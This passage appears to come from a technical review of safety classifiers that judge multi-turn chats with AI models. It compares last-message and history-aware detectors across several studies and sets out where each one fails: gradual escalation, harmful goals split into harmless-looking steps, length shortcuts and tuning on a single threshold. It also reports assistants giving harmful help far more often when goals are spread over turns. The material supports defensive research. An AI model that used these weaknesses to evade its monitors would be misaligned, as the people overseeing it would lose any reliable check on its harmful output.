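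Harmful conversations are usually much rarer than that. Suppose 10,000 conversations all end with "Write that out as a list with the quantities", and 10 of them are harmful. In most of the others, "that" is probably a recipe or a shopping list. A last-message classifier must give all 10,000 the same score, so at any threshold it flags all of them or none.

Now suppose the histories contain a pattern that is 200 times likelier in harmful conversations than in harmless ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by 200:

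$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid \text{pattern}, u)}{P(Y=0 \mid \text{pattern}, u)} = \frac{10}{9{,}990} \times 200 \approx 0.20.$$

Odds of 0.20 correspond to a probability of about 17%, up from 0.1%. Suppose the pattern appears in 8 of the 10 harmful conversations. It then appears in 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. In the last column of the table, each missed harmful conversation counts 20 times as much as a false alarm.

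| Rule | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag none | 10 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Flag all | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Flag those with the pattern | 2 | 40 | 42 | 80 |

The pattern roughly halves the uncertainty about the label, from 0.0114 to 0.0059 bits per conversation. But flagging nothing still produces the fewest errors, 10, because even a 17% chance of harm is well below 50%.

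Few developers would accept that rule, since it lets every harmful conversation through. If a miss is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag whenever the probability of harm exceeds $1/(1+c)$. With $c = 20$, that threshold is 4.8%, which lies between 0.1% and 17%, so the history now changes the decision and reduces the weighted error total from 200 to 80. Five out of six alarms would still be false, which may be acceptable if an alarm leads to human review but much less so if it ends the conversation.

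These calculations describe a classifier that uses the history perfectly and ignores anything irrelevant, so extra text never hurts it. But Huang and colleagues found that language models sometimes carry errors and irrelevant details from their own earlier replies into later answers. They studied answer quality, not safety verdicts, but a guard model is also a language model and may have similar trouble with a long transcript. So even when $I(Y; H \mid u)$ is positive, which means a better classifier is possible, adding the transcript may not produce one.

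### Openly harmful endings and output classifiers

A defender of last-message classifiers could accept the mathematics but doubt that it matters much. The classifier checks every user message as it arrives, so a harmful conversation gets past it only if every message does. Many such conversations end in an openly harmful request, because the user eventually has to ask for what they want. If a vague request like "write that out" gets through, an output classifier can inspect the reply, which spells out what "that" means.

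A classifier that sees only the last message can still catch many harmful conversations. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, includes dialogues that move from a benign message to a suspicious one to a harmful one. A last-message classifier could catch the harmful message without seeing the earlier ones. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) scored every user message and flagged a conversation if any message raised an alarm. Their detector missed 6.3% of harmful conversations when it saw each message alone and 4.2% when it also saw the user's earlier messages.

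In the same experiment, the detector flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations without the history and 22.0% with it. About half of the harmless test conversations contained harmful or toxic vocabulary, so both rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Still, the history did more to protect harmless users than to catch harmful ones. The objection overlooks this benefit, which doesn't depend on whether harmful conversations end with an openly harmful message.

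The classifier is least needed when the last message is openly harmful. In tests on single messages, Karne (2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*) found that safety classifiers are best at catching bluntly worded requests, which the assistant mostly refuses anyway.

*MTMCS-Bench* has a second type of dialogue, in which the user states a harmful aim at the start and then asks questions that appear more neutral. A last-message classifier should flag the opening message. But if the application blocks only that message and lets the conversation continue, the classifier judges each later question as though the user had never stated the aim. The classifier may not need the full text of the history to avoid this, since a record of the earlier flag would already be evidence that later questions may be harmful.

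Output classifiers fill part of the gap. For the request about quantities, the reply would list them, and an output classifier could judge the reply without reading anything earlier. The chain rule still applies, with the newest message and its reply $r$ in place of the message alone. The remaining term, $I(Y; H \mid u, r)$, is close to zero when the reply contains everything relevant to the judgment.

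It stays positive when the user collects harmless pieces, because each reply contains only one of them. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines this problem in image generation, where a user can spread a hateful story over several pictures, and concludes that judging one prompt or one picture is then not enough. In the case of the false claim of verification, an output classifier could notice a Social Security number in the reply, but the reply would look the same whether or not the caller had passed the check.

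An output classifier also can't correct a false alarm from the input classifier. If the input classifier blocks the question about slugs, the assistant never writes a reply, so the output classifier has nothing to judge.

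## How much detection changes when the history is added

Researchers can measure what the history contributes by running the same detector on the same conversations with and without the earlier turns. Comparing two different products would not show this, because they also differ in size, training data and policy. In tests that held the detector fixed, adding the history greatly improved one detector, usually made another worse, and barely helped a group of detectors trained on whole dialogues.

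### A detector that improved with the history

In the experiment by Qiu and Li described earlier, the detector raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer harmful conversations when it also read the user's earlier messages. Its overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 89.3%.

The detector, JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference), compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples. A small encoder first turns the text into a vector. Qiu and Li trained the encoder on pairs of examples labelled harmful or harmless, so that texts with the same label get similar vectors and texts with different labels get dissimilar ones, a method called contrastive training. They then clustered the harmful and harmless vectors separately and kept the centre of each cluster as a prototype.

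To score a new text, JDPI measures its distance $d_h$ from the nearest harmful prototype and its distance $d_b$ from the nearest harmless one:

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}.$$

The constant $T$ controls how strongly a difference between the distances affects the score. With $T = 0.5$, a text at a distance of 0.2 from the nearest harmful prototype and 0.6 from the nearest harmless one would score 0.69. JDPI would flag it, because the threshold in the main experiment was 0.60.

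Qiu and Li tested JDPI on 896 conversations from a 2024 dataset by Gibbs and colleagues. In the harmful ones, the user disguises words with a substitution code and spreads the instructions over several messages. The dataset omits the assistant's replies, so "history" here means only the user's earlier messages. Qiu and Li replayed each conversation one message at a time and counted it as flagged if any score reached the threshold.

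Even without the history, JDPI scored every user message as it arrived, so the experiment did not test how well a detector can judge a conversation from its last message alone. The rule gave JDPI several chances to catch a harmful conversation, but also several chances to raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it would flag $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of harmless conversations with ten user messages.

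### Why most of the improvement was in false alarms

Converting Qiu and Li's percentages into counts shows where the improvement came from.

| Type of conversation | Number | Errors without history | Errors with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 568 | 36 missed | 24 missed |
| Harmless, with harmful or toxic vocabulary | 160 | 120 flagged | 72 flagged |
| Completely harmless | 168 | 48 flagged | 0 flagged |

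With the history, JDPI made 108 fewer errors, including 96 fewer false alarms. It had much less room to improve on harmful conversations because it already caught 532 of the 568 without the history.

The completely harmless conversations show how the false alarms arose. A user's first message has no history, so JDPI gives it the same score in both conditions. With the history, JDPI flagged none of these 168 conversations at any point, so it cannot have flagged any of their first messages. All 48 false alarms must therefore have come from later messages that JDPI flagged when it read them alone. (Zero alarms in 168 conversations doesn't mean the true rate is zero. A rate as high as about 1.8% would still be consistent with this result.)

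JDPI's training probably explains part of the difference. Qiu and Li selected the detector and its threshold using complete prompts, each containing the whole request in one message. A message from the middle of a conversation is only a fragment, so adding the user's earlier messages also gave JDPI text closer to what they had tuned it on. A detector tuned on individual messages from conversations might raise fewer false alarms even without the history.

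The reduction in false alarms is also more consistent than the reduction in misses. Qiu and Li refined the encoder in five rounds and tested it after each one. The main results come from the fifth round. Adding the history lowered the false-positive rate in all five tests, by between 10 and 33 percentage points. It reduced misses in only three tests, and in the other two they rose from 2.8% to 4.9% and from 1.4% to 4.2%.

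A poorly chosen threshold can hide any benefit from the history. Qiu and Li also trained a simple linear classifier on vectors from the same encoder. After the fifth round, it flagged every conversation in both conditions. This would happen if it flagged every first message, because under the any-message rule a conversation stays flagged once any message is flagged. The fourth round was the only one after which the classifier didn't flag every conversation. In that round, adding the history cut its false-positive rate from 80.5% to 30.5% and raised its miss rate from zero to 1.9%.

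### A detector that did worse with longer inputs

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that looks for signs of harm inside the language model. The detector uses GradSafe, an existing method for single prompts, which scores a text in three steps.

1. It pairs the text with a short agreeable reply, "Sure", and calculates a loss, which is larger the less likely the model considers that reply.
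2. It calculates the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss. It keeps only the parameters for which harmful and harmless prompts give the most clearly different gradients.
3. It compares this gradient with a reference direction, the average gradient from a set of known unsafe prompts.

The score is the cosine similarity between the two,

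$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S} L(x),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss for text $x$, $\theta_S$ is the selected set of parameters and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the reference direction. The score is highest when the gradient points in the same direction as the reference. The calculation needs access to the model's parameters, but the model doesn't have to write a reply.

Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to windows of one to seven consecutive user messages, with one window ending at each message, and gave each conversation its highest window score. They also ran a version that joined all the user's messages and scored them once. They tested on 537 harmful conversations, all jailbreaks written by people, and 2,000 harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real chats with AI assistants. They chose the WildChat conversations to have a similar range of lengths to the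 jailbreaks. The table shows the AUROC for two language models.

| User messages scored together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All, scored once | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector worked best when it scored each message alone. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless conversations, it caught 50.8% of jailbreaks when scoring single messages but only 32.0% when scoring all the user messages together. In conversations with at least seven user messages, the AUROC was also higher for single messages (0.86) than for all of them together (0.74). As in Qiu and Li's experiment, the single-message version checked every user message, not only the last.

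Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution. Harmless messages contribute gradients that have little to do with the reference direction, so they pull the combined gradient away from it. In a simplified case, suppose one harmful message has a gradient that matches the reference exactly, and $k$ harmless messages have gradients of the same length at right angles to the reference and to each other. If the gradients simply added together, the score would be

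$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k}},$$

which is 1 for the harmful message alone and 0.5 once three harmless messages join it. Real gradients don't add this neatly, but the example shows how a detector can lose a signal that is still in the text.

Dilution doesn't explain the results on Qwen, where scoring all the messages together worked best. But the detector barely worked on Qwen. The best AUROC was 0.59, and its confidence interval overlaps the one for single messages. The Qwen results are better evidence that the method transfers poorly between models than that history helps it.

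The detector also failed on attacks that escalate gradually from innocent questions. Sheta and colleagues used Crescendo, an automated method for such attacks, to produce 149 successful jailbreaks of Llama. The AUROC was 0.50 for single messages, 0.31 for windows of three and 0.32 for all the user's messages together. Values below 0.5 mean that the detector tended to score the attacks lower than ordinary conversations. The researchers found that the user's messages were mostly neutral and formal, and that the harmful content typically appeared in the assistant's replies, which the detector never read.

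The choice of harmless conversations affected detection more than the amount of history did. With windows of three messages, the AUROC on Llama was 0.98 when the harmless examples were clean, machine-written chats and 0.76 when they were real chats from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the machine-written chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

Sheta and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the same user messages. Its AUROC on the human-written jailbreaks was 0.45 with windows of three messages and 0.44 with all the messages. On the Crescendo attacks, it was 0.14 with single messages and 0.19 with all of them. The model tended to rank attacks below ordinary chats in every condition, so we can't learn much from these results about how much history would help a guard model that worked. The researchers blame the set-up, since Llama Guard is meant to check both prompts and replies, and they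 gave it only the user's side. Some of the WildChat conversations they counted as harmless also contain jailbreak templates, which may have lowered the scores further.

JDPI and GradSafe both did best on text that resembled what their developers had used to tune them. JDPI's developers used complete prompts, and it improved when it read the messages together. GradSafe's reference direction comes from single prompts, and on Llama it was most accurate on single messages. If this were the whole explanation, a reference built from multi-turn conversations should help GradSafe. Sheta and colleagues tested one in a pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, and it had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original reference. The pilot showed no improvement, but it was too small to rule one out.

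### Conversations that end with the same message

A detector trained on whole dialogues may not use the earlier turns. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built detectors for harmful chat dialogues, including harassment and the promotion of illegal activities. One identified the type of harm with an average F1 of 0.93 on a large test set. The researchers then wrote 60 pairs of dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English, to test whether such detectors used context.

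Both dialogues in a pair end with exactly the same message, but the earlier messages make one dialogue harmful and the other harmless. The speaker endorses something or recruits people for it in the harmful version, and reports or opposes it in the harmless one. For instance, "They pay every Friday" could end either an attempt to recruit someone into a scam or a warning about one.

Unlike the experiments with JDPI and GradSafe, this one included a true last-message test. Yu and colleagues ran seven saved models on the final message alone and then on the full dialogue. A model that sees only the final message must give both dialogues in a pair the same verdict, so it can't classify both correctly. Reading the full dialogue removes this limit, but no model classified more than 2 of the 60 pairs correctly. Guessing each dialogue's label at random would get 15 pairs right on average.

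Adding the history changed some verdicts, often from correct to incorrect. All seven models flagged more harmless dialogues when given the earlier messages. Their false-positive rates ranged from 45% to 52% with the final message alone and from 55% to 72% with the full dialogue. With the full dialogue, every model flagged the harmless versions more often than the harmful ones. The best model classified both versions correctly in 2 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 46, and got both wrong in 12.

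This may be because the models responded to alarming words in the earlier messages without identifying the speaker's attitude. A warning about a scam may well describe the scam more explicitly than an invitation to join one. Yu and colleagues wrote the pairs to be difficult and assigned the labels themselves, without an independent check, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary conversations. The test does show that a detector can do well on a standard test set and still fail to identify what the earlier messages imply about the last one.

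This problem is older than AI chat assistants. Yu and colleagues cite 2020 research in which detectors of toxic comments gained nothing from seeing the surrounding conversation. They also cite evidence that context changed 38.3% of human judgements, so it did contain information that mattered to people.

### More steps of a harmful task

In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave guard models increasing amounts of text from harmful tasks for computer-use agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. Each of the 2,653 tasks divides a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate individually. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.11% of the tasks when given only the first step and 27.03% when given all the steps. The smallest Qwen3Guard model's detection rate rose from 2.30% to 16.59%.

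The increase is large, but both models still missed most of the tasks even with every step available. The flagging rates may have risen because the guard models recognised how the steps fitted together, or because a later step was suspicious enough by itself. Feng and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they compared the first step with the whole task, not the newest step with and without the earlier ones. Every task is also harmful, so the test doesn't show how often the guard models would flag a long harmless task.

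### Harmful replies from assistants

Much of the evidence that multi-turn conversations are dangerous comes from tests of assistants, not classifiers. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, introduced HarmAmp, a benchmark of harmful goals that take several steps to achieve. They tested three assistants on 132 of these goals, once with a single query that stated the whole goal and once with a language model playing the user. The simulated user followed a plan and based each message on the assistant's previous replies. The table shows the share of conversations in which the assistant produced harmful content, as judged by the guard model WildGuard.

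| Assistant | Whole goal in one query | Goal spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

Llama complied with 13 of the 132 goals when it received each goal in one query, and with 114 when the simulated user worked through each goal in steps. Some of this difference may come from the benchmark's design. Guo and colleagues kept only goals that divide naturally into at least three stages, and a longer conversation contains more replies in which WildGuard can find something harmful. But the gap is large and appears for all three assistants.

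Attacks spread over several turns don't succeed more often against every model. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time over several turns. However, all three Amazon Nova models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single prompts.

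These figures show that the setting affects how often assistants give harmful help. The HarmAmp comparison didn't include an input-side classifier, so the figures aren't evidence that one failed. A last-message classifier might have flagged some of the conversations in which the assistant gave harmful help. In the paper's illustration, for instance, a later user message openly mentions drug use and a false persona. Guo and colleagues tested guard models in a separate experiment, as a comparison for their conversation monitor, TrajSafe, but they gave every guard model the full dialogue history, so that experiment can't show how much the history contributed.

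## Combining a score from each message

Combining one score from each message takes the least computation and storage of any way to use the conversation history. A last-message classifier already produces a score every time the user writes, so the application only has to save the scores and combine them. The classifier still reads each message just once, and the application doesn't have to keep the text.

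### Four ways to combine scores

Let $s_i$ be the score of the user's message number $i$, and $t$ the number of messages the user has sent so far. The assistant's replies have no scores. The simplest rules are:

- the any-turn rule, which raises an alarm if $s_i \ge \tau$ for at least one message
- the maximum, $m_t = \max(s_1, \dots, s_t)$
- the mean, $a_t = \frac{1}{t}(s_1 + \dots + s_t)$
- the decaying sum, $r_t = \lambda r_{t-1} + s_t$, which starts from $r_0 = 0$ and shrinks the old total by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before adding each new score.

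At the same threshold, the any-turn rule and the maximum flag the same conversations. The maximum also gives each conversation a score, which researchers need to calculate an AUROC.

As with JDPI, either rule lets false alarms build up over a long conversation. If a classifier flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 20-message conversations with at least one alarm is

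$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18.2\%.$$

To cut that share to 1%, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per message, and with a threshold that strict, the classifier would usually miss more harmful messages.

Real errors are rarely independent, because people tend to stay on one subject. If a classifier misreads one question from a toxicology student, it will probably misread the next one too. Suppose all the false alarms fall in 2% of conversations, where the classifier flags half of the messages. The rate per message is still 1%, but only about 2% of 20-message conversations now raise an alarm. Fewer users are affected, but those who are can hardly use the assistant. The share of conversations with an alarm could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how the errors cluster, so a developer has to measure that share on whole conversations.

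The mean has the opposite weakness. If one message scores 0.9 and 19 others score 0.05, the mean is 0.09, lower than for a conversation that scores 0.1 throughout. An average also can't exceed the highest score in it, so ten messages at 0.4 look no worse than one. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) calls this limit the "weighted-average ceiling" and argues that it makes weighted averages unsuitable for scoring multi-turn risk. Its formula instead adds the highest score to measures of how persistent the risk is and how many categories of risk appear. It caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations. The attacks came from a collection of adversarial prompts and the harmless conversations from real chats, so some of the attacks may have been easy to catch from a single message.

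### The decaying sum and conversation length

A decaying sum can raise an alarm when no single message looks bad. The table uses $\lambda = 0.7$ and an alarm threshold of 0.7. The scores rise in the first conversation. The second conversation is harmless, and every message in it scores 0.25.

| User message | Rising score | Total | Steady score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
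| 2 | 0.30 | 0.440 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.708 (alarm) | 0.25 | 0.548 |
| 4 | | | 0.25 | 0.633 |
| 5 | | | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 6 | | | 0.25 | 0.735 (alarm) |

The rising conversation triggers the alarm at the third message, although its highest score is only 0.4. If the same three scores came in reverse order, the total would reach only 0.606 and wouldn't trigger the alarm. The maximum and the mean are the same for any order, so they can't distinguish between the two cases.

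The harmless conversation triggers the alarm just by continuing. With a steady score $s$, the total approaches $s/(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.833 when $s = 0.25$. Any steady score above 0.21 will eventually trigger the alarm. The score needed is 0.7 for a single message, but only 0.32 per message over three messages and 0.24 over six. Long conversations about medicine or computer security could easily keep scoring above 0.21. A developer who tested the rule only on short conversations would not notice the problem.

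One remedy is to subtract the score of a typical harmless message before adding anything to the total. *SafeDream* (2026), which aims to detect jailbreaks early, does this with CUSUM, a statistical method from 1954 for noticing when a sequence of measurements has changed. It first converts each score to log-odds, then updates a running total $G_t$:

$$\Lambda_t = \ln\frac{s_t}{1 - s_t}, \qquad G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa),$$

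where $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If the typical harmless score is 0.25, $\kappa$ is −1.10. The steady conversation then adds nothing and its total stays at zero, while the rising one goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.94.

This corrects for length only if the user resembles the average. If a nurse's harmless questions each score 0.35, every message would add 0.48 to the total, which would grow without limit because it doesn't decay. CUSUM also depends on scores rising during an attack. When they did not, a CUSUM monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) caught only 12.11% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15.1% of harmless conversations.

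### The highest score in the history

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe software that chooses which of several language models should handle a request and can also reject the request. One of its jailbreak checks compares each user message with two sets of examples, one of known jailbreak attempts and one of ordinary requests. An encoder turns the message and the examples into vectors, and the score is

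$$\delta(m) = \max_{j \in J} \cos(m, j) - \max_{b \in B} \cos(m, b),$$

where $J$ is the set of jailbreak examples and $B$ the set of ordinary ones. If a message has a similarity of 0.62 to the closest jailbreak example and 0.47 to the closest ordinary one, it scores 0.15. The software computes the example vectors in advance, so at run time it only has to encode the user's messages and compare them.

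Liu and colleagues subtract the second similarity so that one threshold will work with different encoders. This helps if an encoder gives all texts fairly high similarities, since that raises both terms equally. But if an encoder spreads similarities over twice the range, the differences double too, and the developer would need a new threshold.

With the history setting on, the check scores every user message in the conversation and raises an alarm if the highest score is at least 0.10, the default threshold. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to catch gradual escalation, in which each message may look harmless, but the check raises no alarm if every message scores below 0.10. Their argument also assumes that an attacker must at some point send a clearly adversarial message. A check on the newest message would already have caught that message when it arrived.

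Like the scan proposed for Drupal, taking the maximum score over the history therefore helps mainly when an earlier check did not run, or when the application blocked one message and let the conversation continue. However, a single wrongly flagged message causes every later request to be flagged while that message stays in the history.

### Three signals and a weighted sum

Mishra and colleagues propose a framework that measures how the conversation is changing instead of scoring each message for harm. It calculates three signals after each exchange.

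The first signal is drift from the opening intent. An encoder produces a vector $e_0$ for what the user first asked and a vector $e_t$ for a summary of the conversation after exchange $t$. The drift is

$$S_1(t) = 1 - \cos(e_0, e_t),$$

which is 0 if the conversation is still about the same thing. Mishra and colleagues call this a weak indicator, since people change the subject for many reasons.

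For the second signal, software extracts people, organisations and places from the assistant's replies and records which facts about each have come out. A person, for example, has six possible attributes: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each attribute has a weight between 0.05 for public information and 0.35 for restricted information. The signal is

$$S_2(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}},$$

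where $w_k$ is the total weight of the facts revealed about entity $k$, $w_k^{\max}$ is the most it could be, and $a_k$ is the share of its attributes revealed. Squaring $a_k$ makes the signal grow faster as a profile nears completion. If a conversation concerns one person and all six attributes have equal weight, $S_2$ is 0.13 after three facts, 0.58 after five and 1 after six. The denominator includes every entity, so a complete profile of one person counts for less in a conversation that mentions many others.

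The third signal, $S_3$, tracks whether the assistant is refusing less often. A keyword search marks each reply as a refusal (1) or not (0), and the software fits a straight line to the recent marks and reverses the sign of its slope. If an assistant refuses three times and then complies three times, the slope is −0.26 and the signal is 0.26. The signal is zero if the assistant has complied every time or refused every time. It can therefore detect a user who gradually overcomes the assistant's refusals, but not one whom the assistant never refuses.

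The framework rescales drift and the refusal trend to lie between 0 and 1, and then combines all three signals:

$$\text{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,\tilde S_1(t) + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\tilde S_3(t).$$

The conversation's score is the highest value this weighted sum reaches. On CoSafe, an existing dataset, the score's AUROC was 0.9999. But every attack in that test had three user messages and every other conversation had one, so counting messages would have separated them perfectly. On the researchers' own harder benchmark, where every conversation has eight exchanges, the AUROC fell to 0.598. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful conversations in a separate validation set, the weighted sum flagged 66.7% of the harmless ones.

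The results varied widely between kinds of attack, which the overall figure does not show. The AUROC was 0.985 when the user split a prohibited request into fragments and 1.000 when the user wore down the assistant's refusals, but only 0.159 when the user collected facts about a person. The harmless conversations in that last group were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognisable names and places than the harmful ones, so the second signal tended to rank them as riskier.

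Changing the weights didn't fix the sum. On a later version of the benchmark with five kinds of attack, the default weights gave an AUROC of 0.523. The best combination in a systematic search reached 0.784, but it put 95% of the weight on the refusal trend and none on drift. When Mishra and colleagues compared attacks of three user messages with real chats of the same length, the AUROC was 0.083. Ordinary users had changed the subject more than the attackers had, so drift tended to score the real chats higher than the attacks.

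### CRA-Net

Mishra and colleagues then replaced the weighted sum with CRA-Net, a small recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters. After each exchange it receives eight numbers $x_t$. Three of them are the signals above. The others are the length of the reply, the position in the conversation, the number of newly mentioned entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and a score from an ordinary single-turn filter. The network combines these with an internal vector $h_{t-1}$ from the previous exchange:

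$$h_t = \text{GRU}(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b).$$

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a standard component that learns what to retain from one step to the next. Unlike a weighted sum, it can learn that drift matters more when sensitive information is also accumulating. In training, every exchange has the label of the whole conversation, and errors on later exchanges count for more.

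A recurrent network can also learn to count exchanges and use conversation length as a shortcut. To discourage this, Mishra and colleagues added a second output that predicts the length from $h_t$. Training adjusts this output to predict length accurately, but adjusts the rest of the network to make that prediction harder, so $h_t$ should end up containing little information about length. A variant called CRA-Net DA applies the same method to the type of attack.

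The researchers also had a language model reword the sentences they had built the benchmark from, to see which methods had learned particular phrasing. The table shows the AUROC on each version for three kinds of attack.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 |
| Trained classifier using each feature's maximum | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 |
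| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the original wording, CRA-Net looked far better than a classifier that took the maximum of each feature and ignored message order. Most of that advantage disappeared after the rewording. CRA-Net DA lost nothing, which suggests that its extra training removed some dependence on wording.

Neither version handled unfamiliar attacks well. When researchers trained CRA-Net DA on four kinds of attack and tested it on the fifth, its average AUROC was 0.647. When the fifth kind was fragmented requests, the AUROC was 0.259, well below chance. The network reached 0.929 on a set of human-written attacks it had not trained on, so it does not depend entirely on the benchmark's sentences. But Mishra and colleagues advise against treating it as a general guardrail.

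False alarms are also sensitive to the threshold. On the benchmark with five kinds of attack, the researchers first chose thresholds meant to catch 90% of attacks. With these thresholds, CRA-Net flagged 80% of ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. When the researchers chose new thresholds using 1,000 ShareGPT chats, CRA-Net DA's threshold rose only from 0.476 to 0.492, but its false alarm rate on those chats fell from 100% to zero. A small change in the kind of conversation could presumably raise that rate again.

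The reported recall figures also conflict. CRA-Net DA is said to catch 90% of the test attacks at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, but raising the threshold can't increase recall on the same scores. The result at 0.492, the threshold Mishra and colleagues recommend for deployment, needs an independent check.

### The path of a conversation

A working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore goes further in treating a conversation as movement. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, turn every message into a vector $v_i$, so that a conversation of $N$ messages becomes a path through $N$ points. They then calculate features of the path, including its length, the distance between its two ends, and how direct it is:

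$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1} - v_i \rVert, \qquad D = \lVert v_N - v_1 \rVert, \qquad \eta \approx \frac{D}{L}.$$

A conversation that wanders and returns to its starting topic has a large $L$ and an $\eta$ near zero. Other features describe timing, such as the longest stretch over which a coordinate keeps falling. The researchers calculate all these features for the full conversation, the user's messages alone and the assistant's messages alone, then train a simple classifier on them.

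They tested the method on 7,525 attacks generated with Crescendo, the automated escalation method, against four language models. The classifier predicted which attacks succeeded with an AUROC of about 0.99, but almost all of that performance came from the length of the attacks. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight exchanges, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. Removing the number of exchanges from the features made no difference, because the length of the path gives nearly the same information.

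To remove this advantage, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the 2,926 conversations with at least six exchanges and cut each one to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the encoder and classifier. Precision was about 30%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

They also estimate how much of the original performance came from length. If the features are normally distributed, an AUROC corresponds to a separation $d$ between the two groups, with $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives $d = 3.35$, and 0.70 gives $d = 0.74$. The squares of independent contributions add up, so the shape of the path accounts for $0.74^2/3.35^2$, or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. The division is rough because the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations, but it shows how badly unequal lengths can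 distort a comparison.

The remaining signal appears early. With only the first two exchanges, the AUROC was still 0.61. Llama Guard 4 reached 0.49 on four exchanges and 0.57 on six. Ozmen and Majumdar conclude that path features can detect an attack earlier than a content classifier can.

That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because every conversation in it was an attack. Llama Guard is meant to recognise unsafe content, and if it had flagged every attack with equal confidence, it would have scored 0.5 in this comparison. The path features predicted which attacks would succeed. Without harmless conversations in the test, we can't tell how well these features would separate attackers from ordinary users, who also change direction and return to earlier topics.

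### Relations that scores don't capture

Any rule that uses only the message scores, $F(s_1, \dots, s_t)$, must treat two conversations with the same sequence of scores alike, however complicated $F$ is. The user who collects one private person's employer, neighbourhood and working hours can combine the answers to find that person, but a user who asks for one person's employer, a second person's neighbourhood and a third person's working hours can't. If every question scores 0.2, both conversations have the scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, and both decaying sums end at 0.438. No threshold can separate the two users, because the scores don't record whom each question was about.

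The accumulation signal in the framework by Mishra and colleagues could separate these two users because it keeps a record for each person. Its designers anticipated that relation and stored the facts needed to detect it. The record would not show that two substances are dangerous together unless someone had added substances and their combinations to it. Path features have a similar limit because they measure the distance between two messages, which can be the same whether or not the second completes the first.

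The last row of the CRA-Net table suggests how much information can be lost when messages are reduced to scores. When GPT-4o-mini read the transcripts, it ranked every harmful conversation above every harmless one, including the reworded ones on which the weighted sum was close to chance. The researchers generated those conversations from templates, which probably made them easier to tell apart than real ones. But the transcripts clearly contained evidence that the weighted sum had mostly lost.

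## Learned models that combine turn representations

A classifier can save an encoder's vector for each message, which retains more information than a score. The vector carries information about the message's subject, so two messages that both score 0.2 can have very different vectors. The classifier learns how to combine the vectors from different turns during training. CRA-Net, the recurrent network by Mishra and colleagues, also learns how to combine turns, but it receives only eight measurements that its designers chose.

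A recurrent network merges each new vector into a running state of fixed size, so it doesn't need to keep the earlier vectors. A transformer can keep a vector for every turn and compare them all for each classification. DeepContext uses a recurrent network, while a detector from the security company Zscaler uses a transformer.

### One update in DeepContext

Albrethsen and colleagues built DeepContext at Highflame, a vendor of security software for AI systems. Suppose an employee has asked about the company's expense policy, then about receipts, and now asks how often anyone checks them. DeepContext already has a state $h_{t-1}$ from the first two messages, and it processes the third in four steps.

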